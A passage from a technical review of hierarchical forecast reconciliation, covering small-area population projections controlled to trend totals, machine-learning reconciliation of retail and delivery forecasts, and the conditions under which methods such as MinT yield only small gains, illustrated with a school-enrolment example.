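Errors of that size usually come from places that grew very fast and then filled up. Suppose a tract of farmland became suburbs in the 1990s and grew from 500 people to 5,000. The Hamilton–Perry ratios would be about ten, so the method would project 50,000 people for 2010. The straight line would project 9,500. If the land ran out and the tract had only 6,000 people in 2010, the first projection would be too high by 733% and the second by 58%. In a tract that grew from 4,000 people to 4,200, the two methods would give almost the same total, so controlling could hardly help.

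Baker and colleagues say that MAPE-R gives the more accurate picture when there are such outliers. By that measure, controlling made most of the male projections worse, yet they conclude that the controlled projections are more accurate. Which measure matters depends on the planner. Controlling makes sense for a county that has to avoid building a school for 50,000 people who never arrive, because it guards against very large errors at a small loss of typical accuracy. The typical error matters more to a planner with 50 settled districts.

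The figures for all females are unreliable. The average error was 19.1% before controlling. After controlling, it is 29.7% in the paper's table and 27.9% in its text, but Baker and colleagues report in the abstract that controlling reduced it. They attribute the increase to a statistical paradox caused by age groups of different sizes. That is hard to believe, because controlling multiplies the numbers of males and females in a tract by the same factor. It should not cut the male error by a quarter and raise the female error by half. The table also gives the same figures for women aged 85 and over before and after controlling, which looks like a copying error.

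The male bias of −6.1% also needs caution, because almost every male age group has a positive bias after controlling, and the straight-line method applied to the whole country would have been 1.7% too high. Part of the difference comes from averaging percentage errors. If the projection is 10 elderly men in each of two tracts, and the census finds 5 in one and 15 in the other, the combined total is right, but the errors are +100% and −33%, which average +33%. Small age groups therefore look over-projected even when their sum is correct. The separate age groups are a better basis than the totals for judging controlling, and they show the same pattern of fewer extreme errors and slightly worse typical ones.

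Controlling applies the same factor to every age, so it cannot correct an error that affects only some ages. It brought the bias for males over 65 close to zero but left the forecast for under-fives 14.6% too high.

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply elsewhere. Baker and colleagues dropped every tract that had an empty age and sex group in any of the three censuses, about 11% of the original 73,607, so the results leave out many of the smallest and most unusual places. The test also covers a single decade, in which national growth slowed from 13% to 10%. Slowing growth favours a straight-line forecast, which adds the same number of people again, over one that multiplies by ratios.

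### Trend totals with demographic detail

Baker and colleagues took the detail from demographic methods and the total from a straight-line projection, whereas planners usually assume that demographers supply a reliable total and cruder methods fill in the detail. Others have done the same as Baker and colleagues, and Wilson and colleagues' review of small-area methods summarises the results, though mostly without error figures.

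Wilson (2016), the review's lead author, projected the populations of local government areas in New South Wales with several versions of the cohort-component method, including Hamilton–Perry. The projections were much more accurate when controlled to totals from an average of simple extrapolations. Once the totals were fixed, the choice of demographic method mattered less. The best version, which models migration in both directions between an area and the rest of the country, was only slightly more accurate than the others. Hamilton–Perry came close to it except at the oldest ages.

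Reinhold and Thomsen (2015) ran a similar test over ten years for districts in Lower Saxony, Germany. They used the cohort-component method with and without migration, and also adjusted its results to match totals from four simple methods: a straight line, no change, a constant share of the larger area's population, and a share that follows its past trend. The average of all these forecasts had slightly lower errors than any single one, both for total population and for age groups. This is some evidence for adjusting the total, as reconciliation does.

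Studies of totals alone give similar results. Rayer (2008) tested five simple methods on 2,482 US counties. The straight-line method did slightly better than the other four, and an average of all five did about as well or better. Wilson (2015) tested small areas in Australia, New Zealand, and England and Wales and found modest gains from averaging, mostly when the average combined a method based on an area's share of the national population with one based on its share of national growth.

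A straight line can forecast the total population of a small place more accurately than a method that tracks people by age. The cohort method's advantage is that it uses the number of people in each age group, but this matters much less for the total population of a small place, where migration can outweigh everything else. The method's ratios or rates also include the effects of past migration, and applying them to a growing population compounds any error.

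The demographers' forecast of 1,000 pupils covers one age band, most of whose members are already on a school roll or in the births register, so it resembles the age detail in these studies more than their totals. If the demographers' figure for the region's whole population were 1% above its past trend, controlling to the trend would cut the pupil forecast to 990, even though the extra 1% might consist entirely of retired people. The results for tracts and districts are a good reason to doubt a cohort-component forecast of a small area's total population, but only a weak reason to doubt one of next year's pupils.

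### Demographic totals above local forecasts

A direct test of the planner's problem would take a published demographic total, reconcile it with algorithmic local forecasts according to their reliability, and compare the result with later counts of births, pupils or patients. None of the studies above does all of this. Wilson and colleagues' review leaves out enrolment forecasts, so it provides no such test for pupils. The Italian intensive-care forecasts combined a national model with regional ones, but the national model was a curve fitted to recent patient numbers. Several studies come closer because they place a demographic forecast for a larger area above the local ones in the hierarchy.

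Hauer (2019) projected every US county to 2100 by age, sex and race and adjusted the results to match national scenarios developed for climate research. He modified the Hamilton–Perry method to avoid runaway growth, multiplying shrinking groups by their past ratio and adding the past change to growing ones. A group that grew from 100 to 150 people is projected to reach 200 next instead of 225, and one that fell from 100 to 50 is projected to fall to 25 instead of zero. An ARIMA model forecasts the ratios and the changes, so the method is partly demographic and partly algorithmic.

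In a test covering 2000 to 2015, this mixture was slightly more accurate than ratios alone or changes alone. Wilson and colleagues describe the test as a comparison of ways of projecting the counties, so it does not isolate the effect of the national control. Baker and colleagues report that nationwide evaluations of Hamilton–Perry for areas of about this size, including Hauer's and Wilson's, found errors of 6 to 16%.

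Tayman and Swanson (2017) adjusted the local ratios using a forecast for a larger area, instead of scaling the local results. If an independent forecast implies that the ratio for an age group will fall by 4% in the larger area, the method lowers that ratio by 4% in each small area. They compared this with averaging the ratios of two past decades and with extending the trend in the ratios. Applying the larger area's change was the most accurate of the three methods for counties in Washington State and census tracts in New Mexico.

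The national figures show why this use of a demographic forecast can work. The ratio for children reaching 10 to 14 fell from 1.118 in the 1990s to 1.078 in the 2000s, a drop of 3.6%. A national forecast that predicted this drop would have removed nearly all the 3.7% excess in the earlier example. The correction can also differ by age, which a single scaling factor does not allow.

*Using Synthetic Adjustments and Controlling to Improve County Population Forecasts* tests controlling and this kind of borrowing, called a synthetic adjustment, on US counties. Both improved the forecasts most clearly in counties with fewer than 30,000 people and growth of 15% or more. Similarly, in the tract results, a few places with extreme projections accounted for most of the benefit. A planner could therefore control only the small or fast-growing areas to a cautious total, leaving settled areas close to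 their own forecasts.

Smoothing local ratios can improve projections even without a forecast for the larger area. Inoue (2017) found that blending the ratios of small areas in Japan with those of the surrounding prefecture improved the projections, and Baker and co-authors (2014) reduced errors by averaging each urban tract's projection with those of its neighbours. Like reconciliation, these methods pool noisy local evidence, but they do so before or during the projection instead of afterwards.

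Studies that divide a larger total among small areas have had mixed results with holding each area's share constant. For small areas in a region of Greece, Xanthos and co-authors (2013) found that constant population shares gave the lowest errors over ten years. For US counties, Rayer found that constant shares did not do particularly well.

Cameron and Cochrane (2017) come closest to the planner's situation. They divided cohort-component population forecasts for larger regions of New Zealand among small areas, using a detailed land-use model and regressions. In a test on the recent past, the method was about as accurate as one simple model and slightly less accurate than another. Good regional totals evidently did not make up for local shares that were no better than those from simple methods.

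Climate researchers have gone further and divided national projections among grid squares. Chen and co-authors (2020), for example, used machine-learning algorithms to forecast the population of small grid squares across China up to 2050. In form, this closely resembles combining a demographic total with algorithmic detail. Wilson and colleagues note, however, that many of the models in this literature have never been comprehensively tested for accuracy.

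## Reconciling machine-learning forecasts

Demographers have rarely tested combining a trusted forecast of the total with algorithmic forecasts of the individual series, but researchers have run several such tests on retail sales and deliveries, where data arrive daily or even half-hourly. Most of the forecasts in these tests come from machine learning, which changes the reconciliation problem because a single model often forecasts every series.

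### One model for every series

A forecaster can fit a separate *local* model to each district or train one *global* model on all the districts at once. According to *Automobile demand forecasting*, local models capture what is peculiar to each series but need more computing as the hierarchy grows, while global models use patterns shared across series and are generally more accurate. *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting* (Zhao and Abolghasemi, 2024) also found global models more accurate on retail sales. Its version of MinT uses structural weights and treats the errors as unrelated, so the comparison does not measure how similar a global model's errors are to one another.

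The district forecasts' errors are probably correlated, because a mistaken pattern in the model affects every district at once. With many series, this correlation greatly increases the error of their sum. Suppose a region has 50 districts, each with a typical error of 10 pupils. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the sum is 71 pupils. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, it is 280. A planner who puts only variances into $W$ assumes the error is 71, and so gives the sum of the district forecasts about 16 times too much weight relative to the demographic total. Shrinkage only partly corrects this, since shrinking the correlations to 0.12 still implies a typical error of 185 rather than 280.

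The same correlation makes a good outside total more useful for correcting the district forecasts. If the demographers' regional forecast has an independent error of about 24 pupils, MinT with the correct $W$ cuts each district's typical error from 10 pupils to 8.3. If the district errors were independent, the typical error would fall only to 9.9, because the total reveals little about any one district. The total has to come from a different source because one from the same model would largely repeat the district errors.

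Forecasters can also reduce the shared error during training. If all 50 district forecasts are 5 pupils too high, their squared errors add up to 1,250, but the squared error of the total is 250², or 62,500. Training a model to minimise both will therefore mainly reduce the shared error. *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023) tested this kind of training on retail sales with LightGBM, a fast version of gradient boosting, and added up the forecasts to get the totals. The error across all series was about 13% lower than with ordinary squared-error training, while the error for individual products did not change.

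### Learning the adjustment from past forecasts

Linear methods take the same share of every gap off a given forecast. Learned reconciliation replaces the fixed shares with a machine-learning model. *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* introduced the method, which works like this for the region and its two districts:

1. The forecaster picks a past year, fits the base models to the data available then, and forecasts the next year for the region, A and B. Repeating this for each later year builds up a record.
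2. For each year, the record holds three forecasts and the number of pupils that A and B turned out to have.
3. The forecaster trains one model to predict A's outcome from the three forecasts, and another to predict B's.
4. This year's base forecasts of 1,000, 620 and 440 go into both models, which return new forecasts for A and B.
5. Adding the two gives the region's forecast, so the result is always coherent.

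The paper uses *random forests*, which average many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the records, and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

Decision trees can treat large and small gaps differently. Suppose that in past years with a gap above 40 pupils, a turning point was usually under way and A's forecast was 45 too high on average, while smaller gaps were mostly noise. A tree can split the records at 40 and lower A's forecast to about 575 this year, but leave it almost unchanged in a year with a gap of 20. MinT would subtract half the gap in both years. The trees can also leave out a forecast that has never helped.

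The method has no equivalent of the condition $GS=I$, so it can change forecasts that already add up. It also cannot hold an official total fixed.

The method was tested on two datasets. The first is 20 years of monthly Australian tourism data for 76 regions, 27 zones, 7 states and territories, and the whole country. The second covers 55 breakfast products over 120 weeks, with data for each product's total, two retailers and six distribution centres per retailer. ARIMA models supplied the base forecasts, with price as an extra input for the retail series. The forecasts ran 12 months ahead for tourism and 8 weeks ahead for retail, from 61 starting dates for each dataset. The table shows the percentage by which the random-forest version reduced the average absolute error, scaled for the size of each series. A minus sign means the error grew.

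| Data | Level | Against bottom-up | Against MinT with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism | Country | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| | States | 8.2 | −0.8 |
| | Zones | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| | Regions | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Retail | Product total | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| | Retailers | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| | Distribution centres | 13.9 | 14.2 |

On the tourism data, the learned method was hardly more accurate than MinT, although its national forecasts were 17% less biased. The gain on the retail data was large, and the paper attributes it to the two retailers' different promotion patterns, which make a linear combination of all the forecasts unsuitable. But with squared errors, which penalise large misses more, the random forest's average gain over MinT fell to 5%, and XGBoost was 1% worse than MinT.

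Top-down forecasting leaves the forecast of the total unchanged, so its results show how accurate the total was before reconciliation. The random forest cut the total's average absolute error by 17% for retail and by 0.3% for tourism, but the squared-error measure for tourism rose by 2%.

### Half-hourly deliveries in London

*Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning* (Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms, 2024) extends the method to hierarchies that add up across areas and time. Its main data come from a delivery platform that sets couriers' pay partly from demand forecasts. London has 117 delivery areas in 18 zones, and the half-hourly forecasts have to add up to the hourly and daily ones. Each area has its own model, whose inputs are the half-hourly forecasts for every area, every zone and the whole of London, plus the area's own hourly and daily forecasts.

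They forecast a week ahead over 31 weeks. The next table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the error of the unadjusted seasonal ARIMA forecasts. The linear column gives the best of five methods.

| Period | Level | Linear | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour | Areas | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| | Zones | 6 | 27 | 26 |
| | London | 9 | 41 | 44 |
| Day | Areas | −59 | −12 | −19 |
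| | Zones | −105 | −16 | −13 |
| | London | −109 | −11 | −2 |

The half-hourly gains are large, and they matter most to the platform. However, XGBoost with its standard settings made the half-hourly area forecasts 2% worse. Tuning the settings made it as accurate as the random forest, but took about 600 seconds per model instead of one second.

Reconciliation made the forecasts of London's daily total less accurate. Before reconciliation, the average error was about 5%. The best linear method doubled it, probably because its weights ignore the correlation between errors at different times of the same day, which makes the sum of 34 half-hourly forecasts look far more accurate than it is. The learned methods increased the error less, but the unadjusted forecast was still more accurate than every learned version for all four kinds of base forecast that Rombouts and her co-authors tried. In Manchester,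 however, the learned methods improved the forecast of the daily total both before and after a sudden change in local demand.

That change came in June 2023. A month later, the unadjusted half-hourly forecasts for Manchester's areas still had an average error of 72%. The best linear method reduced it only to 69%, while the random forest reduced it to 42%. The random forest adapted quickly because Rombouts and colleagues retrained it every week on the latest four weeks of forecasts and outcomes, while the base models learned from 24 weeks of data, most of it from before the change.

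A similar correction would help a district where a private school has just opened, but there would be far less data to estimate it from. A year of school censuses provides one record for each area, compared with 952 from four weeks of half-hourly deliveries.

### Why demographic records are too short

The tourism models trained on between 108 and 168 monthly records for each region, and the retail models on between 26 and 85 weekly records. A demographic office with five past vintages has only five records. In the tourism and retail experiments, the random forest could not split a group of records smaller than a minimum size, which the tuning procedure set between 10 and 50. Even with a minimum of 10, a forest trained on five records would make no splits and would return roughly the average of the five past outcomes, whatever this year's forecasts were.

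Even with a long record, a random forest can under-predict a growing series, because its prediction is an average of outcomes it has seen and cannot exceed the highest of them. District B has never had more than 410 pupils, so the forest could not predict 440. A planner could avoid this by training the forest to predict the error of B's forecast instead of B's enrolment, because errors stay in a similar range as the district grows.

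Pooling all the districts' records in one model helps less than it seems to, because fifty districts over ten years give 500 records but only ten errors of the demographic total. Reducing the number of inputs is more useful. FoRecoML, the software for learned reconciliation that Girolimetto and colleagues describe, can restrict the inputs for each bottom series to its own forecast and those of the totals above it. The restricted model still needs past base forecasts and outcomes for all those series, whereas OLS needs no past forecasts or outcomes. For most demographic planners, a linear method with roughly estimated variances is therefore the practical choice.

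### The M5 competition: steering detail by a total

The closest large test of combining a strong forecast of the total with algorithmic forecasts of individual series is the M5 competition of 2020, whose results appeared in 2022. Competitors forecast the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores in three US states. Products are also grouped by department and category, so the hierarchy has 42,840 series on 12 levels, of which 30,490 are single products in single stores. Most of these bottom series are *intermittent*, with many days of no sales. All 12 levels counted equally in the score, so the one series for total sales carried as much weight as the 30,490 bottom series together.

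Anderer and Li (2021), in *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, describe the entry that came second, which Anderer built. It has three parts:

- N-BEATS, a neural network for forecasting, predicts total sales. It learned from the 24 series on the top five levels.
- LightGBM, with a separate model for each store, predicts every product. Its inputs are prices, dates, holidays and similar features, with no recent sales.
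- A *loss multiplier* connects the two. It changes how heavily LightGBM's training penalises forecasts that are too low.

Anderer searched for the multiplier that brought the sum of the product forecasts closest to the N-BEATS total. He then averaged the forecasts from five multipliers around that value and added them up to get the forecasts for every higher level. The final forecasts are therefore coherent but match the N-BEATS total only approximately.

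Suppose one product sells ten units on one day in ten and nothing on the others, while a second sells either 9 or 11 units a day, equally often. Ordinary squared-error training forecasts their averages, 1 and 10. A multiplier of 1.2 penalizes forecasts that are too low 20% more heavily, which raises the first forecast to 1.18 but the second only to 10.09. The method therefore assigns most of the gap to series with erratic sales. This resembles reconciliation with estimated variances, except that each forecast moves roughly in proportion to its typical error instead of its variance.

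This method suits intermittent sales better than school enrolments. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, with typical sizes of 30 pupils for A and 17 for B, cutting the two forecasts by a combined 60 pupils would require a multiplier of about 0.04. Training would then almost ignore forecasts that were too low. The new forecasts would be about 582 pupils for A and 418 for B, between the 575 and 425 from sharing the gap by variance and the 585 and 415 from controlling. A planner can get these figures by arithmetic, without retraining.

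Second place is good evidence that the entry worked as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed compared with the two forecasting models. LightGBM had no direct information about recent sales, so the N-BEATS total supplied the overall level, much as demographers supply the effect of a small year group. However, N-BEATS learned from the same sales history, whereas a births register adds information that the detailed series lack. The scoring also favoured a method that improved the totals even if it made forecasts for single products less accurate. A planner who has to staff individual schools would weigh the totals and the individual series differently.

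### How much the detail is worth

An accurate total is little use without good shares for dividing it among the series. In *Hierarchical Demand Forecasting at Walmart*, Rohan used older Walmart data, covering weekly sales from 2010 to 2012 for 45 stores and 81 departments. One gradient-boosting model forecast sales for roughly 3,300 combinations of store and department. Rohan then used the last 12 weeks to compare four ways of making the forecasts at different levels add up. The table shows the typical error in dollars.

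| Method | Departments | Stores | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 2,987 | 57,176 | 999,798 |
| Top-down from the chain, past shares | 4,848 | 94,406 | 1,002,698 |
| Top-down from each store, past shares | 4,498 | 57,294 | 1,002,718 |
| Learned correction | 3,044 | 55,613 | 932,247 |

Splitting the chain's forecast by past shares made the department forecasts 62% worse, and splitting each store's forecast made them 51% worse. Fixed shares do not adjust for promotions or seasonal departments. The top-down and bottom-up errors for the chain were about the same, so top-down forecasting had no gain at that level to offset the loss. A planner whose total forecast is more accurate than the sum of the parts would lose less, but splitting by past shares can greatly reduce accuracy when the local forecasts are good.

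The learned correction is simpler than learned reconciliation. A separate regression rescales each department's forecast using only that department's record, and the rescaled forecasts are then summed. This improved the chain's forecast by 7% but made the department forecasts slightly worse. Rohan concludes that the correction is significantly better than bottom-up for departments, but his table shows an error of $3,044 for the correction and $2,987 for bottom-up. His test also favours bottom-up under the sign convention stated with it.

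Top-down methods do much better when the detail is mostly noise and the shares are allowed to vary. In *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*, Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026) forecast only about 0.3% of the series in the M5 hierarchy, all of them large aggregates. They use exponential smoothing, reconcile these forecasts with the normal-distribution version of MinT, and draw thousands of possible totals. The method then splits each total among the products at random, based on how their sales have varied together in the past. For example, it might split a total of 1,000 pupils into 590 and 410 in one draw and 575 and 425 in the next. The parts add up to the total in every draw, and the spread of the draws gives a range for each product.

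This method had the lowest error of all those compared, averaged across the levels, on both M5 and a larger set of grocery sales. The score measures error in whole forecast ranges instead of single numbers. The method would have placed 11th of 892 teams in the part of M5 that scored ranges. The M5 run, with about 40,000 series, took five minutes on a laptop.

The Walmart departments and the M5 products come from the same company, so the type of business does not explain the opposite results. A department's weekly sales contain promotional and seasonal patterns that a model can predict, while a product that sells once a fortnight gives a model almost nothing to learn from. Zambon and colleagues also model how the shares vary, whereas Rohan's top-down methods fix them. In a demographic hierarchy, districts with hundreds of pupils resemble the departments, and villages with a few births a year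 resemble the products. A planner could reconcile the demographic total with the district forecasts, then split each district's births among its villages by past shares.

### Pre-trained models

Since about 2024, forecasters have also been able to use *pre-trained* models, large neural networks that have learned from series in many fields and can forecast a new one without further training. They appeal to planners whose districts have only a few years of data. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) applied such models to M5 and three other sets of sales data. Its method groups the series by store, category or department for training and forecasting, then combines the forecasts of several different networks, which improved accuracy at several levels of the hierarchy. Those gains came from grouping and averaging, so they do not show how much reconciliation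 with a separate total would add.

The weights need particular care with these models. One network forecasts every district, so its errors are likely to be correlated across districts, as with any global model. The usual rolling-origin test can also understate those errors. If the network's training data included the published enrolments or births for past years, its errors for those years will be too small, just as in-sample residuals are. Only outcomes from after the training data end give a fair estimate, and an annual series may have just one or two such outcomes.

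## When the gains are small

Reconciliation cut the error of Shang's state-by-sex forecasts by a third, but in other tests it changed errors by less than 1%. Much of the difference depends on how closely a forecast's error correlates with the gap between the forecast of the total and the sum of the series forecasts.

### The gain formula

Take a forecast with error $e$ (the forecast minus the outcome) and subtract a share $g$ of the gap $d$ from it. The new error is $e-gd$, and its variance is

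$$
\operatorname{var}(e-gd)=\operatorname{var}(e)-2g\,\operatorname{cov}(e,d)+g^2\operatorname{var}(d).
$$

Plotted against $g$, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is at $g=\operatorname{cov}(e,d)/\operatorname{var}(d)$, which is the share MinT uses, and the variance there is

$$
\text{new variance}=\operatorname{var}(e)-\frac{\operatorname{cov}(e,d)^2}{\operatorname{var}(d)} .
$$

The fraction is the gain, meaning the reduction in variance. It is a square divided by a variance, so it is never negative, but it is zero when the error and the gap are uncorrelated. As a proportion of the original variance, it equals the squared correlation between the error and the gap. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25% and the typical error by 13%, while a correlation of 0.1 reduces them by 1% and 0.5%.

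In the base case, the errors are independent, with variances of 600 for the region, 900 for A and 300 for B, so the gap has a variance of 1,800. Reconciliation reduces A's error variance by 900²/1,800 = 450, or half. With several sums, the same calculation uses all the gaps together, and the new variances are the diagonal of $W-WC'(CWC')^{-1}CW$.

The formula assumes that the forecasts are unbiased, that the planner knows $W$, and that the series are linked by sums. The formula holds only approximately for rates, and Girolimetto and colleagues found that reconciliation may then no longer be guaranteed to improve the forecasts.

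The gain is small when the forecasts share most of their errors, when one source is much less accurate than the other, when one total covers many small series, or when the forecasts are already about as good as they can be. Badly estimated weights can turn a small gain into a loss. The table gives error variances for the base case and four variations.

| Situation | Region, before | Region, after | District A, before | District A, after |
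|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 600 | 400 | 900 | 450 |
| Both sources miss a migration shock | 6,600 | 6,400 | 2,400 | 1,950 |
| Poor total | 10,800 | 1,080 | 900 | 832.5 |
| 100 small series instead of two districts | 600 | 450 | 18 (each series) | 17.9 |
| Poor total, equal weights | 10,800 | 4,933 | 900 | 1,633 |

### Errors that every forecast shares

Suppose families move into or out of the region in numbers that neither the demographers nor the algorithm foresaw. The resulting change in pupil numbers has a variance of 6,000 (a standard deviation of about 77 pupils), and half of the change falls on each district. This adds 6,000 to the region's error variance and 1,500 to each district's.

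Like the employer's closure described earlier, the shock cancels out of the gap. Reconciliation still reduces the region's variance by 200, but from 6,600 instead of 600. The region's typical error falls from 81.2 pupils to 80.0, or 1.5%, compared with 18% in the base case. District A's error falls more, by 10%, because it receives only a quarter of the shock's variance.

The planner also cannot detect the problem from the gap between the two forecasts, which is typically 42 pupils with or without the shock, so both may be badly wrong even when they nearly agree.

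Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this case in a simulation. Their hierarchy is a total and two parts, and each part follows the same hidden factor plus its own noise. They forecast each series as well as possible from its own past, using the true parameters so that estimation error would not affect the result. Over 10,000 one-step forecasts, the average squared errors of the three series summed to 8.600. MinT with the true weights reduced the sum to 8.569, a gain of less than 0.4%.

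Wickramasuriya varied the correlations between shocks to different series. One simulated hierarchy had 36 bottom series in six groups, with 100 past observations of each. MinT with shrinkage cut the squared error across this hierarchy by 35% when the correlations were a mixture of positive and negative, and by 17% when none was negative. Shocks that move together add up in the totals instead of cancelling, and reconciliation cannot remove them.

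### One source much worse than the other

Now suppose there is no shock and the demographers' forecast of the total is poor, perhaps because they relied on migration figures from an old census. Its error variance is 10,800, a typical error of 104 pupils. The gap's variance is 12,000, and 90% of that comes from the total, so the gap contains little information about district A. Reconciliation lowers A's error variance only from 900 to 832.5, which reduces its typical error by 3.8%.

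Replacing the demographers' forecast for the region with the sum of the two district forecasts reduces the variance from 10,800 to 1,200. Reconciliation reduces it by only another 10%, to 1,080.

Reconciliation helps a planner more in the opposite case, when the forecast of the total is accurate. If the total had a variance of 60, reconciliation would lower it only to 57, but would cut A's variance from 900 to 257 and B's from 300 to 229, because poor forecasts improve most when combined with an accurate one.

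Combining two forecasts may not improve on the better one when their errors are correlated. For a direct forecast of a total and the sum of the forecasts of its parts, there is no gain when the correlation between their errors equals the smaller typical error divided by the larger one. In the Australian unemployment data of Li and colleagues, the direct forecast's typical error was 59% as large as the bottom-up forecast's, so a correlation of 0.59 would have left no room for improvement. A correlation of that size is plausible when ARIMA models produce both forecasts from the same monthly data. Reconciliation did make the forecast of the total worse, but MinT with shrinkage reduced the typical error by 23% for the six groups by length of job search and by 10% for the most detailed series.

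### One total over many small series

A total whose forecast has an error variance of 600 may cover 100 small series instead of two districts. If each series forecast has an independent error with a variance of 18, their sum has an error variance of 1,800, and the gap between the total forecast and that sum has a variance of 2,400. Reconciliation reduces the total's error variance by 600²/2,400 = 150, or a quarter. It reduces each series' error variance by 18²/2,400 = 0.135, or 0.75%, which lowers the series' typical error by less than 0.4%.

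A single gap between the forecast total and the sum of the 100 series forecasts cannot show which of those forecasts is wrong. If the gap is 40 pupils, the best adjustment takes 0.3 of a pupil off each series. A score averaged over the whole hierarchy can hide how small this change is, particularly if it gives more weight to the top levels, as it did in the M5 competition.

In *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation*, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto measured the difference between levels on Australian tourism data for 1998 to 2016. The data had 304 bottom series, which split visitor nights by region and purpose of travel, and 221 sums of those series. They trained on windows of 96 months, forecast up to 12 months ahead, and did not allow negative forecasts. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the average squared error of automatic exponential smoothing. A minus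 sign means the error grew.

| Bottom-series forecasts | Reconciliation | 221 sums | 304 bottom series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal averages | None needed | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| Seasonal averages | MinT with shrinkage | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Exponential smoothing | MinT with shrinkage | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Both, results averaged | MinT with shrinkage | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Both, results averaged | One level at a time | 5.6 | 2.9 |

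Exponential smoothing produced the forecasts of the sums in every reconciled row. The last method adjusts the bottom-level series to agree with one higher level, repeats this for each higher level, and averages the results.

The sums gained about four times as much as the bottom series when MinT used exponential smoothing throughout. A 1.1% reduction in squared error lowers the typical error by about half a percent, too little for anyone planning for a single place to notice.

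### Forecasts that are already good

In the same experiment, MinT helped more when the base forecasts were weaker. Seasonal averages, which repeat the average of past Januaries, Februaries and so on, forecast the bottom series less accurately than exponential smoothing. MinT cut their squared error by 1.7%, compared with 1.1% for exponential smoothing. Averaging the results from both kinds of forecast helped more than either alone. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto conclude that combining forecasts helps most when the existing ones are poor, as Hollyman and colleagues had found on the same data. The differences are small and come from a single dataset, but the conclusion fits the formula.

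The percentage gain from reconciliation shrinks as forecasting methods improve because better methods remove some kinds of error but not others. They remove the forecasters' own mistakes, which differ from one forecast to the next and so create the gap between the forecast of the total and the sum of the series forecasts. They leave the unforeseeable shocks, which create no gap because the shocks to the series add up exactly to the shock to the total. If every forecast in the hierarchy instead became twice as accurate and the correlations between the errors stayed the same, the percentage gain would not change.

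In the migration shock example, both offices might improve their methods until the variances of their own errors fall by three quarters, to 150, 225 and 75, while the shock stays the same size. Reconciliation would then reduce the region's variance by 0.8% instead of 3%, and A's by 6.5% instead of 19%. The planner's forecasts would be better than before, even though reconciliation would improve them less.

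Controlling the US census tracts likewise helped mainly where the projections were very poor.

### Weights that are wrong

All of these gains assume the best share of the gap for each series. A different share $g$ raises the variance above its minimum by

$$
(g-g^*)^2\operatorname{var}(d),
$$

where $g^*$ is the best share. Any share between zero and $2g^*$ still improves the forecast, and anything outside that range makes it worse.

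With the poor total forecast, A's variance is lowest when A is adjusted by 900/12,000 = 7.5% of the gap, and any adjustment above 15% makes A's forecast worse. OLS weights the three series equally, so it adjusts A by a third of the gap, which raises A's variance from 900 to 1,633. B's rises from 300 to 1,433. The sum of the three variances still falls from 12,000 to 8,000, because the region's variance falls by more than half. OLS therefore reduces the sum of squared errors, as guaranteed, but makes both district forecasts much worse.

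The tourism data had the same pattern. Before Di Fonzo and Girolimetto ruled out negative forecasts, equal weights raised the average squared error of the 304 bottom series by 13.9% and left the sums almost unchanged.

MinT's shares are estimated regression coefficients, so even when they are right on average, their sampling error adds to the forecast error. With one gap, normal errors and $T$ years of records, estimating the share raises the error variance above its minimum by an average of $1/(T-2)$ of that minimum, or an eighth with ten years. Using the estimated share is therefore more accurate than leaving the forecast alone only if the squared correlation between the error and the gap is above $1/(T-1)$, or 11% with ten years.

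District A's gain of 50% in the base case passes this test easily. With the poor total, its gain of 7.5% would need 15 years of records to pass, and the region's 3% gain under the migration shock would need 35 years. One of the 100 small series would need 135 years. The added variance grows with each extra sum. The region with two districts and two age bands has five sums, so with ten years of records the variance of each series would be 125% above its minimum.

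Shrinkage and variance-only weights reduce this problem by estimating less. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024) compared the choices in simulations. With base forecasts from Gaussian process regression, a flexible way of fitting curves, variance-only weights reduced the typical error by 6%, MinT by 3.2%, and an iterative version of MinT by 4.2%. In the tests on seasonal patterns, MinT did better, with an average gain of 2.6%, so variance-only weights are not always the better choice for short records. The gains were modest in both cases.

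Bias can also cancel the gain. *REGAIN* (Li, Hu and Kang, 2026) splits the change in average squared error into the fall in variance, which is never negative when the covariances are right, and the change in squared bias, which can be positive or negative. In the example, if the total is biased and a district's forecast is not, reconciliation passes the district its share of that bias. The loss exceeds the gain once the total's bias is larger than the typical gap, which is 42 pupils in the base case for both A and B. A demographic total that is 30 pupils too low still improves the district forecasts, but one that is 60 too low makes both worse.

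### Dropping the unbiasedness condition

MinT itself is part of the reason the gains are small. Under the condition $GS=I$, a linear method adjusts forecasts only in response to the gap between the forecast total and the sum of the series forecasts, so it cannot correct errors that leave this gap at zero.

Suppose the demographers' and the algorithm's forecasts all predict twice the growth that occurs. This year they are 1,060 pupils for the region, 620 for A and 440 for B. These already add up, so MinT changes nothing. But a regression of past changes in enrolment on the forecast changes would reveal the bias, and halving the forecast growth gives 1,035, 610 and 425, which also add up.

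The general version of this idea is the method that Wickramasuriya proved to be, in theory, at least as accurate as MinT for every series. Its name is MinT-U, for "unconstrained", and it uses

$$
G=\operatorname{E}[\,b\,\hat y'\,]\;\operatorname{E}[\,\hat y\,\hat y'\,]^{-1},
$$

where $b$ is the list of bottom-series outcomes and $\operatorname{E}$ stands for the long-run average. The rows of $G$ are the coefficients from regressing each district's pupils on all three base forecasts.

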